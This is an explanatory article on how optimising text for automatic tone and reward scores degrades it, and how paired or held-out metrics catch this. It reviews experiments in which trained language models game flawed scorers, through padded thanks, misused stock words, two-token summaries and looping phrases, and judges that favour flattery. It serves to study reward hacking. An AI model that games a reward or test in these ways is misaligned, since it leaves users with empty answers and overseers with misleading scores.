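# How text gets worse while its tone score improves, and how paired metrics catch it

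## What a tone score measures and how text is optimised for it

A tone score is a number that a computer program gives to a text to show how positive, warm, polite or playful it sounds. Marketing researchers and psychologists use tone scores to sort more reviews and social media posts than people have time to read. Developers of language models (programs that write text by predicting one word after another) use them to compare models and to train new ones. The main attraction of these scores is that they cost less than human readers, who are still the best judges of a text. *Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee and Dušek, 2024) describes human evaluation as expensive, slow and hard to reproduce, so automatic scores are the everyday substitute.

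The substitute works less well once somebody starts writing to raise the score. A company that trains its chatbot to sound warm may get warmth, but also stock phrases, padding, flattery or plain errors, because none of these necessarily lowers the score. One safeguard is a paired-metric check, in which the developer names a target metric that a change should raise and one or more guard metrics that it must not lower. The change counts as a gain only if it meets both conditions. A scorer is any automatic procedure that turns a text into a number, and how it works helps explain why the guards are necessary.

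### Four kinds of scorer

The first tone scores came from word lists such as the General Inquirer, on which work began in 1966. *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) introduced a newer list for social media. Ten people rated each of more than 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). Hutto and Gilbert kept the 7,500 or so items whose average was not zero and whose ratings did not vary too widely. "Okay" got 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Five rules then adjust these values in context. An exclamation mark adds about 0.29 to the strength of the feeling, and capitals on an emotional word add about 0.73. "Extremely" strengthens the feeling and "marginally" weakens it. A "not" shortly before a word reverses its tone, and the part of a sentence after "but" counts for more than the part before it.

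The program adds up the adjusted values to a total *x* and squeezes that total into the range from −1 to +1. *Event-driven timeseries analysis and the comparison of public reactions on COVID-19* (2021), which applied VADER to tweets about the pandemic, gives the formula:

score = *x* / √(*x*² + 15)

In the sentence "The book was good," only "good" is on the list, so *x* is 1.9 and the score is 1.9 / √18.61, or 0.44. VADER's *Python Code Example* lists the same value. Changing the sentence to "The book was GOOD!" raises *x* to 1.9 + 0.73 + 0.29 = 2.92 and the score to 0.60. Writing "good" three times in a row gives about 0.83. Neither change tells the reader anything more about the book.

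Other word lists use different scales. For example, the commercial program LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) converts its "Emotional Tone" measure into a percentile from 1 to 99.

A trained classifier learns from labelled texts instead of rated words. *Text Style Transfer* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2020), a review of programs that rewrite text in another style, describes a common set-up based on restaurant reviews from the website Yelp. Reviews above three stars count as positive, those below three count as negative, and three-star reviews are excluded. A neural network learns to tell the two groups apart. For each sentence, it computes the log odds *z* that the sentence belongs to the positive group. The function 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) converts *z* into a probability between 0 and 1, with log odds of zero giving 0.5. The classifier that Hu and colleagues used sorted 97.2% of Yelp sentences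 correctly, but only 83.4% of sentences in a second collection, where the task was to separate formal from informal writing.

A classifier like this has learned what satisfied restaurant customers tend to write, so an easy way to raise the score of "The book was good" is to change it to "The food was amazing!" Hu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a program that has to make "the pasta tastes bad!" positive returns "the movie is great!", which has the required tone but no longer mentions the pasta.

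The learned reward model takes two inputs, a prompt and a reply, and puts out one number. Developers train it on choices. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training adjusts the network until the replies that people picked score higher than the ones they passed over. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, write the relation between scores and choices as follows, where *Q* is the prompt, *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the replies, *W* is the reward model's score and σ is the same function that turns log odds into a probability:

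P(*R*₁ preferred to *R*₂) = σ(*W*(*Q*, *R*₁) − *W*(*Q*, *R*₂))

Tone affects the scores even though nobody asks these people about it in particular. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used each of ten reward models to score every word and word fragment in that model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one of the smaller models, "LOVE" scored highest at 4.562, and the highest-scoring lower-case "love" got 4.344. By the formula above, the capitals alone produce a preference of about 55 to 45.

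Vagueness can pay too. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to produce pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature, then compared the choices of four reward models with those of human readers. On vagueness and on jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, and they leaned towards the vaguer or more technical reply far more than people did. On flattery they stayed close to human readers. So a promising upgrade of the book sentence, for a reward model of this type, would be "The book engages readers, offers valuable insights and is rewarding on many levels." (Nobody has scored that sentence; it only follows the pattern.)

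The fourth kind, the model judge, is a general-purpose language model given an instruction such as "Rate the warmth of this reply from 1 to 10." It returns a number or, if given two texts, picks the better one. Some developers use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, instead of a single question. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) warns that two differently worded instructions about the same quality can yield different scores, and that polished, wordy text may score well even when its facts are wrong.

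In the same experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, flattery swayed language-model judges much more than reward models. Three commercial models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked the flattering reply in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people picked it about half the time. Newer models have since overtaken all three, and the percentages may have changed. Unsupported praise can have a similar effect. In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025), a language model that reviewed scientific papers gave higher scores after the experimenters inserted exaggerated claims. In the book example, a reply that combines flattery with unsupported praise might read "You are so right to ask! The book was good, a landmark by any standard."

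### How text gets optimised

Optimising text for a score means changing the text, or choosing among several texts, to raise the score. A writer can do this by hand by scoring a draft, swapping a word and scoring it again. VADER makes this easy because its word list and rules are open to inspection, so the writer can look up beforehand how much each edit will change the score. Hutto and Gilbert count this openness among VADER's advantages.

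With a language model, the developer can instead change the prompt, the standing instruction that the model follows. She writes ten versions, runs the same few hundred customer messages through each, and keeps the one with the highest average score. Mukherjee and Dušek note that language models are highly sensitive to the wording of prompts, so the ten averages may differ widely.

Another way to optimise text is to keep the best of *n* samples. The model writes, say, sixteen replies to one message, the scorer grades them all, and only the top one is sent to the customer. Mukherjee and Dušek mention a style transfer system that ranks several candidates this way and keeps the high-quality ones. This method doesn't change the model, so the selection has to be repeated for every message.

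Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, makes the selection permanent. The developer collects high-scoring replies and trains the model to imitate them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers this procedure as rejection sampling. Afterwards, the model tends to produce on its first attempt the kind of reply that previously had to be selected from several.

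Reinforcement learning applies the same idea in a continuous loop. The model writes a reply, the scorer returns a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. When the scorer is a reward model trained on people's choices, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert describes the reward in that method as "at best a proxy objective", so developers add a constraint on how far the algorithm optimises for it.

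An early experiment shows what the restraint does when the score is explicitly one of tone. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took GPT-2, a language model of that year, and trained it to continue passages from books in a positive tone. In one version the scorer was a classifier that had learned from Amazon product reviews, and its log odds served directly as the reward *r*. The model did not train on *r* alone, however, but on

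*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log( π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*) )

Here *x* is the opening passage and *y* the continuation, ρ is the probability of that continuation under the original model and π its probability under the model in training. The second term penalises drift from the original model. If a continuation has become much more probable than it was in the original model, the logarithm is large and the reward shrinks. The developer sets the strength of this penalty through β. Ziegler and colleagues write that without this term the model would produce incoherent continuations. With a looser limit on drift, the model reached higher rewards, but its samples read less naturally.

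Ziegler and colleagues also trained a version on 5,000 human choices instead of the classifier's tone score. When people compared the two for positive sentiment, they preferred the version trained on human choices 77% to 23%. The model trained on the tone score was therefore worse even at sounding positive. The exact margin may not be reliable because, as Ziegler and colleagues note, they had no estimate of how much results vary between training runs. People also often disagreed about sentiment. Given four continuations, the researchers and the hired labellers chose the same one 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

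Optimisation can also happen without editing or training. A company might run two versions of its chatbot, score the replies of both for tone and keep the version with the higher average. Each decision selects slightly for tone, and after twenty of them the chatbot may have become much more gushing without anybody intending it.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, states that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. VADER is a fair illustration because it was a good measure to begin with. On some 4,200 tweets, its scores correlated at 0.881 with the average rating of twenty people, compared with 0.888 for a single human rater. But people had posted nearly all of those tweets for their own reasons, and in such text, capitals and the word "great" usually accompany real enthusiasm. The correlation doesn't show how well VADER measures text that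 someone has tuned to it by adding capitals to raise the score.

LIWC relies on the same regularity. Its *How It Works* concedes that "mad" can express joy as well as anger, but says this seldom matters because a happy writer will normally use several other positive words. It also advises some scepticism about any text shorter than 25 to 50 words. Both points are sound for writers who are expressing a feeling, but they offer little protection when a procedure selects texts for their positive words. Many customer-service replies are also barely 50 words long.

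Some of the damage happens without such tricks. Mukherjee and Dušek report that in style transfer, scores for preserving content tend to fall as scores for matching the new style rise, which they attribute to the difficulty of separating style from content. For example, changing "The food is tasteless" to "The food is delicious" makes the tone positive by reversing the claim.

### Three replies to one customer

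Suppose a customer writes to an online shop's chatbot, "My order arrived broken. How do I return it?" The three replies below and their tone scores are invented. The scores run from 0 to 1, like a classifier's probabilities.

| Reply | Text | Tone score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Send us your order number and a photo of the damage. We will email you a prepaid label. Pack the item in any box, attach the label and take it to a post office within 30 days. | 0.50 |
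| B | I'm so sorry your order arrived broken, and I'm happy to help. Send us your order number and a photo of the damage, and we'll email you a prepaid label. Then pack the item in any box, attach the label and take it to a post office within 30 days. Thank you for letting us know! | 0.80 |
| C | Thank you so much for reaching out! We truly appreciate you and are thrilled to have you with us. Your happiness means the world to our team, and we are always delighted to help. Thank you again, and have a wonderful day! | 0.99 |

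A and B contain the same instructions. B scores higher than A, and most customers would probably prefer it too, which is why a tone score is useful. But C scores higher than B, even though it has no instructions and does not mention the damage. Leaving out the damage may even help C's score, since a word like "broken" is more likely to lower a score than raise it.

If all three replies are among the samples, a best-of-*n* procedure sends C. Fine-tuning on the top scorer teaches the model to write C, and if a chatbot that writes B is compared with one that writes C, the shop gets the chatbot that writes C. How quickly C replaces the other replies depends on how often the model writes it and how strongly the developer selects for a high tone score.

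A reply can have a tone score of 0.99 and still be irrelevant, repetitive, generic or inappropriate. It may not answer what the customer asked. It may repeat its thanks, or use the same thanks as thousands of other replies. It may serve equally well for someone asking about opening hours. It may also be too cheerful for a customer whose order has just arrived broken.

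## How optimisation turns a scorer's mistakes into stock phrases

Every scorer is wrong about some texts. To follow what happens to those mistakes, write the score *S* of a text as its true quality *Q*, meaning the rating that careful human readers would give it, plus an error *E*:

*S* = *Q* + *E*

Suppose the online shop's customers would give 0.60 to reply A (plain instructions), 0.80 to reply B (the same instructions with an apology and thanks) and 0 to reply C (only thanks). These ratings are fictional, like the tone scores. A's tone score of 0.50 then has an error of −0.10, B's score of 0.80 has no error, and C's score of 0.99 has an error of 0.99.

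A high score can come from high quality or from a large error, and a procedure that selects for *S* has no way of telling which. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which quality and error both follow a bell curve and have nothing to do with each other. A text with score *s* then has, on average, the quality

mean *Q* + (*s* − mean *S*) × Var(*Q*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*E*))

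where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is one half, so a text that scores ten points above average is on average only five points better. The other five points are error. With a more reliable scorer, whose error has a quarter of the variance of quality, eight of the ten points are real.

Errors of this kind make a gain smaller than it looks, but quality still rises whenever the score does. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that such errors alone can't explain their experiments, in which quality first rose and then fell. Quality could fall if, for example, large errors were concentrated among the highest-scoring texts, such as Reply C.

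### What the penalty on drift does

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty β log(π/ρ), which compares a text's probability under the new model, π, with its probability under the old model, ρ. The average of log(π/ρ) over the texts the new model writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old model, so the method is called a KL penalty. The divergence is zero if the model has not changed and grows as the model drifts. Training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence.

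Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the probabilities that achieve this maximum:

new probability = old probability × exp(score / β) / *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The formula follows because, at the maximum, every text must have the same score after the penalty. If one text still scored higher, the model could gain by writing it more often, which would increase that text's penalty until the scores were equal.

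Suppose the shop's chatbot originally writes A 70% of the time, B 29% and C 1%. With β at 0.1, the exponential factors are about 148 for A, 2,981 for B and 19,930 for C. Multiplying them by the old probabilities gives 104, 864 and 199, which total about 1,168 before rounding. C's new share is therefore 199 / 1,168, or 17%. The table repeats the calculation for two other values of β.

| β | A | B | C | Mean tone score | Mean quality |
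|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 61% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 74% | 17% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | under 1% | 39% | 61% | 0.91 | 0.32 |

With a strong penalty (β = 0.2), the chatbot mostly replaces A with B, and both tone and quality improve. About 95% of its replies still answer the question. At 0.1, 83% do, and customers are no better off than before training, although the tone score has risen from 0.59 to 0.81. At 0.05, the chatbot mostly replaces B with C, and only 39% of replies explain how to return the order. A developer who looked only at the tone score would see an improvement in every row.

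C's rarity at the start gives the shop only limited protection. The chatbot originally wrote B 29 times as often as C, but C's score is 0.19 higher, so C overtakes B once exp(0.19/β) exceeds 29, which happens when β drops below about 0.056. If C had been a hundred times rarer, it would have overtaken B at about 0.024. By weakening the penalty a little further, the developer can therefore turn a bad reply that the original model hardly ever writes into the chatbot's usual reply.

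If β is zero, the best strategy is to write the highest-scoring text every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that even a perfect scorer would not prevent it. If B were the best possible reply to a broken order, the model would send it, word for word, to everyone who reported one. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments in translation, summarisation, story writing and dialogue where training for a reward made the output less fluent and less varied. Strong selection therefore contributes to stock phrases by reducing the variety of what a model writes, and the scorer's errors contribute separately by influencing which phrases are left.

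The penalty also has a limit that the table doesn't show, because a tone score of this type stops at 1 and so C's error can't be much larger than it is. Other scores, such as the log odds that Ziegler and colleagues used, have no ceiling. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare, a model can reach an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while its texts are no better than the original model's. They also prove that optimisation under the penalty improves the texts if the errors are light-tailed. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

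### Where the errors come from

Reward gaming means getting high scores with text that the scorer's designers would reject. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) traces it to three faults in the data a scorer learns from. The data may contain wrong labels, a harmless feature may happen to accompany good labels, or whole kinds of text may be missing.

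Because this is hard to control in ordinary language, they began with Sudoku. Their model received the first 36 to 80 numbers of a valid 81-number grid and had to write the rest. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid was valid. A simple rule determines whether a grid is actually valid, so its true quality isn't open to dispute.

To study wrong labels, Pang and colleagues trained the classifier on a million grids, half of them labelled valid. They deliberately labelled 500 invalid grids as valid, or 0.05% of the data, and these were the only grids that ended in 7. The classifier was right about 99.3% of new grids from the same source, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers gave it.

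During reinforcement learning, the model soon learned to exploit this gap, and about 85% of its grids ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the correct solutions. The average reward rose above 0.8, which implied that over 80% of grids were valid, but the true share stayed below 15% throughout. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 bad ones, got 74.7% right. The wrong labels did little harm until a model was optimised against a scorer trained on them. A tone classifier would have the same weakness if its labellers had carelessly marked every message ending in "Have a wonderful day!" as warm.

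Pang and colleagues chose the KL penalty in the Sudoku runs to give the highest reward, which makes gaming the reward somewhat easier than it would be in practice. They wanted to demonstrate the problem rather than measure how common it is.

A classifier can also learn the wrong rule from correct labels. In a second Sudoku experiment, every label was right, but 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a number among their last nine. The classifier could do well by checking only those nine numbers for repeats, and it scored 99.9% on new examples. Early in training, the model wrote about 133,000 grids without such a repeat. These grids earned an average reward of about 0.98, but 92.8% of them were wrong.

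The same thing happened in translation from Chinese to English. Expert annotators had marked errors in existing translations, and a scorer learned from them to predict whether each word belonged to an error. The experts had found no fault with 98.3% of the ellipses. During the translation model's training, ellipses came to appear in more than three quarters of its translations. BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, never exceeded 21.0 in these runs, compared with 23.1 for a model that had only imitated human translations.

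In another run, the model favoured the word "conduct". It made up only 0.01% of the words in the scorer's data, but about 95% of its occurrences carried the label "no error". One reference translation reported evidence of Zika transmission in 66 countries and regions. The trained model wrote that the countries "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". It also used "have been able to conduct" in sentences about a missing military attaché and a school sports day. In yet another run, "in accordance with" became common.

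This is probably the clearest example of a stock phrase emerging from a scorer's mistake. The annotators rightly didn't object to "conduct", but the scorer learned only that the word was safe, and the model then used it where it made no sense. The overused phrase also changed from one run to the next, which makes it hard to predict. A developer could ban "conduct", but Pang and colleagues suspect that the model would then exploit other words, or features that are harder to notice. Reassuring customer-service phrases are probably just as vulnerable. "Thank you so much" rarely does harm in a real message, so real messages give a scorer few examples from which to learn when it's out of place.

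The remaining fault is a gap in the data. In the third Sudoku experiment, all the classifier's examples ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 ending in another number. The reward again rose above 0.8, while fewer than 10% of the grids were valid.

Pang and colleagues found two such gaps in real tasks. One task was to summarise a group of news articles so that the summary was true to each article. The scorer judged whether a summary was faithful, but its training data included no summaries shorter than seven tokens (words or pieces of words). After the model was trained with this scorer, more than 90% of its summaries had two tokens or fewer. A two-word summary can hardly contradict an article, so the scorer was not clearly wrong to rate these as faithful, but its developers had not designed it to check whether a summary was informative.

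The other task was translation from German to English, with a learned quality score called BLEURT as the reward. Training raised BLEURT on the test set from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of long passages became more repetitive as the score rose. One kept repeating "and then, you know". Of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's own training data, only 58 were highly repetitive (more than 40% of their three-word sequences were repeats), so the scorer had little chance to learn that repetition is bad. On long passages, highly repetitive translations had an average BLEURT score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those with little repetition. A stronger KL penalty did not eliminate the repetition.

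Tone scores often have gaps like this. A classifier trained on restaurant reviews has had few examples of messages about broken parcels, and its high accuracy on reviews is weak evidence of how well it will grade those messages. In all three Sudoku experiments, the classifier's accuracy on familiar data was above 96%. Before training a model against a scorer, a developer therefore needs to test the scorer on the kind of text that training is likely to produce, which usually differs from the text used to build it.

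### When fluency leads to loops

An earlier experiment shows the same faults in two rewards that sound sensible. Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, trained a model to take a passage and an answer within it and write a question with that answer. One reward measured fluency by how predictable the wording was to a separate language model. The other measured relevance by giving the question to a question-answering program and comparing the program's answer with the correct one.

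For one passage about the Methodist church, a person had asked who two of the church's founders were. The answer in the passage was "John Wesley and Charles Wesley", followed by the word "Anglicans" in brackets. The model trained for fluency wrote "according to the writings of the church's founders" over and over. A phrase that has just occurred is easy to predict, so repeating it keeps the reward high. The model trained for relevance wrote "who in anglicans?", which is barely English but includes the word next to the answer, and that was enough for the program to find it.

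In the run that rewarded only relevance, the wording became far less predictable (perplexity, for which lower is better, rose by 226). In the run that rewarded only fluency, the question-answering score fell by 3.7 points. A developer who trained on one measure and checked the other would have rejected both models.

But the paired metric worked as a check only while it was kept out of training. When Hosking and Riedel rewarded fluency and relevance together, both scores improved but the questions got worse. Human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.34 to 3.05 for fluency and from 3.12 to 2.75 for relevance. Questions written by people scored 4.67 for fluency and 4.72 for relevance.

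Across all the rated questions, the automatic scores correlated only moderately with human opinion, at 0.439 for relevance and 0.355 for fluency. They identified the very worst questions reasonably well but did not separate decent ones from good ones. Hosking and Riedel suggest using the scores to filter or rank finished questions instead of training on them. This is encouraging for paired-metric checks, since a guard metric mostly has to detect serious failures and doesn't need to be a good training target.

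### Why a slightly wrong scorer is not slightly safe

One response to these failures is to look for a scorer that is simpler than human judgement but never ranks worse text above better text. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether such a scorer can exist. It calls two reward functions hackable if they rank at least one pair of behaviours in opposite order. Otherwise, a higher score can never go with lower true quality.

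Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all of which matter equally to its owner. If the robot gets one point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the reward is incomplete but unhackable, because it never scores a worse result above a better one. If only the attic earns a point, the reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

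For systems that choose at random among several behaviours, as language models do, the answer is much less favourable. Suppose the shop buys a better scorer that ranks the three replies in the right order, giving 0.80 to B, 0.50 to A and 0.40 to C. A chatbot that always writes A has a mean score of 0.50 and, by the customers' ratings, a mean quality of 0.60. A chatbot that writes B 60% of the time and C 40% has a mean score of 0.64 but a mean quality of 0.48. Despite the correct ranking, the worse chatbot gets the higher mean score because the scorer does not mark C down far enough.

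Skalse and colleagues prove that a system's score can always rise while true quality falls if the system can adjust its probabilities freely, even within a small range. The only exceptions are a scorer that gives every behaviour the same score and one that ranks all behaviours exactly as true quality does. Restricting the system to behaviours with nearly the best score does not prevent this.

If there are only finitely many behaviours to choose from, however, an unhackable scorer that differs from the truth always exists, except in a special case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since added to the theorem. A developer who picks one of ten prompts is in this position, but she can't tell from the theorem whether her own tone score is unhackable. A score that ranks ten prompts correctly may also fail when she adds an eleventh.

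Skalse and colleagues say that this standard may be too strict. A pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if the only reversal involves behaviours that training would never reach. They write that being hackable is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that developers had so far usually managed to avoid it. Still, the proof shows that fixing a tone score's worst mistakes won't make it safe. They therefore recommend training with learned rewards in a controlled setting and validating the result before anybody uses it.

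### How quality rises and then falls

Finding out how far a model can be optimised against a scorer before the text gets worse takes experiments, and measuring true quality at every stage would require an enormous number of human ratings. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

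The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. The shape was regular enough to fit a formula. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score is approximately

*d* (*a* − *b* *d*) for keeping the best of *n* samples, and

*d* (*a* − *b* log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. In the first formula, *a* describes how fast quality improves at the start and *b* how strongly further optimisation works against it. The gain is largest at *d* = *a*/2*b* and has disappeared at *d* = *a*/*b*, twice as far out. Beyond that point, the optimised replies are worse than the ones the model wrote before anybody optimised it.

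Gao and colleagues derived the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then found that it still held at 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted only to existing points. They attribute the fall mainly to texts unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring answers higher as they get longer. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak and softened the fall, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

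In these experiments, the KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping the training early. It limited how far the model moved from the original, but at any given distance, the gold score was no higher than without a penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer still has to find out where the gold score peaks, and she can't tell from the score she is optimising, because it keeps rising.

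Collecting new human choices and retraining the reward model during optimisation should help. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same drift into *k* rounds adds *b* *d* log *k* to the final gain, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows the decline but helps less with each round.

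These results come from GPT-3 models, which are small and old by today's standards, and quality was judged by a gold model rather than a person. If the gold model shares a weakness with the smaller models, such as scoring flattery too highly, the curves won't show it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) nevertheless found the same general shape in methods that train a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality.

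Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) reported a larger test in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which appeared in September 2026. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They kept the best of up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 prompts, and also reweighted the same replies with the exponential formula behind the table above. The height of the peak grew roughly with the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons from which the reward model learns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only about 40%. The pattern also held, a little less neatly, after they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

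Aouad and colleagues' theory sets two limits on the gain in quality, one from the amount of drift and one from the amount of data, and the lower limit applies. Once the KL divergence exceeds roughly log *M*, more drift won't reliably improve quality. They therefore recommend that developers let the permitted drift grow only with the logarithm of the data. This also suggests that a company can't easily solve the problem by buying more labels. They did not train a language model by reinforcement learning or measure how far quality falls after its peak, so their work confirms only part of the earlier result on larger models.

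## People who write for a scorer: company reports and machine-marked essays

People can also learn to write for a scorer if they know roughly how it works and have something to gain from a high score. Managers of American companies appear to have changed the wording of their financial reports after investors began scoring the reports by computer. Researchers have got top marks from an essay-marking program for meaningless essays.

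### Company reports and the 2011 word list

Publicly traded American companies must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which posts them on a website called EDGAR. Investment firms download these reports in bulk and score them automatically, for example by counting negative words. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how Luke Ellis, chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, was coached to avoid words that might lead algorithms to mark down his company.

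Cao and colleagues used a change in the word list used to score reports to find out whether such behaviour was common. For years, researchers had counted negative words with the General Inquirer's Harvard list. The finance researchers Loughran and McDonald found that almost three quarters of the list's negative words, such as "liability", usually aren't negative in finance. In 2011 they published a list made for financial text, which became the leading one for scoring company reports.

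Cao and colleagues first estimated how many machine readers each company could expect. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in a day. For each new report, they averaged the machine downloads of the company's reports from the previous four quarters. Because the average covers only earlier reports, the wording of the new one can't affect it.

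Next, they calculated the percentage of words in each report that were negative according to the new list, and fitted this equation:

negative words = β₁ × (machine downloads × after) + β₂ × machine downloads + other terms

"After" is 1 for reports from 2012 onwards and 0 for reports from 2010 or earlier, and the analysis excludes 2011. β₂ measures any difference between heavily and lightly downloaded companies before the list came out, and β₁ measures how much that difference changed afterwards. The other terms control for downloads by people, the company's size and finances, its usual style, and anything that affected all companies in a given year.

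Finally, they repeated the calculation with the Harvard list. Managers had no new reason to avoid its words in 2011, so it serves as a held-out check, a second measure that nobody is trying to improve.

If one company had about six times as many machine downloads as another (one standard deviation on the study's logarithmic scale), its share of negative words on the new list fell by an extra 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points after 2011. That is about one word in a thousand, or a twentieth of the average share. The Harvard list showed no such fall, and one version of the calculation showed a small rise. The gap between the two counts moved in parallel for the most and least downloaded thirds of reports until 2011, then diverged.

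We would expect a fall in the new list's count alone if managers at the heavily downloaded companies knew which words investors' programs now counted. Better news or a more cheerful style after 2011 should have lowered both counts. Cao and colleagues suspect that some managers replaced words on the new list with synonyms that only the old list treats as negative, which would improve a report's score while leaving the same bad news in it.

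The two lists contain different kinds of words, which weakens the comparison. The words that became 10 to 35% rarer across all reports included "restatement" (a correction of earlier accounts), "misstatement", "closure" and "restructuring". These words name events that may have become less common as the financial crisis receded, while a word like "liability" appears in both good and bad years. Real improvement could therefore have lowered the new count and left the old one unchanged. Cao and colleagues tested this by adding actual restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives to the equation, and the result held.

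The date is also less precise than it seems, because Loughran and McDonald had put their paper online in 2009. Companies of all kinds were using fewer negative words, so machine readers can account only for the extra fall among companies whose reports were heavily downloaded.

Other patterns in the data make it more plausible that companies were writing for the scorer. Companies that were about to raise money, and so had more to gain from a good score, cut negative words more than others. Companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut them less, presumably because playing down bad news could get them sued. In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that can classify whole sentences. The share of negative sentences then fell more at companies whose investors were better equipped to use AI, although those data end in 2019.

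None of this shows that the reports misled anybody. Some of the changes were harmless or even useful, such as tables that software can extract more easily. But the new list's negative words predicted share returns less well after 2011, which made the list less useful to investors. Writing for the scorer would explain this, and so would competition among investors, since a published method of predicting returns often works less well once others know about it.

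### Essays that mean nothing

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for graduate school applicants and the TOEFL test of English, marks essays with a program called e-rater. According to *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), e-rater counts errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, and measures organisation, development, sentence variety, and the length and rarity of words. The score is a weighted sum of these measures, and ETS sets the weights so that it comes as close as possible to the marks that human readers gave to earlier essays.

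Many of these measures are stand-ins. Perelman (2020) writes in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that e-rater assesses organisation and development by counting paragraphs and measuring their average length. He compares such stand-ins to a wall of books in a house. The owner is probably well read, but an interior decorator can also buy books by the foot. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a finding that content accounted for only 1 to 6% of the variation in essay scores from Criterion, a classroom program built on e-rater.

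In 2014, Perelman and three students built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, to see how well an essay with no content could score. It takes up to three keywords and produces mostly grammatical nonsense full of rare words. One of its essays contains the question "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" The team submitted its essays to an ETS practice website for the GRE, where e-rater marked them on a scale of 1 to 6. Feedback on top-scoring essays included the comment that the writer "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue".

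Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists the marks for 38 essays. Sixteen got a 6, eighteen got a 5 and four got a 4. The four essays with a 4 were the shortest, at 481 to 536 words, while every essay with a 6 had at least 896. To reach that length, the team generated two essays from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together. One further essay, at 1,071 words, got a 0 with a warning that it was over the length limit.

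E-rater was the only marker on the practice website. In the GRE, it gave one of two marks, and ETS normally sent an essay to more human markers if e-rater and the first human marker disagreed widely. The experiment therefore shows how badly the program can misjudge an essay, but not that nonsense would have earned a 6 in the exam.

Cahill and colleagues confirmed the problem on a much larger scale by generating 106,239 BABEL essays for five exam tasks. E-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A newer version from 2016, which also measured coherence, gave noticeably lower marks on three of the tasks, but the researchers still considered the marks much too high.

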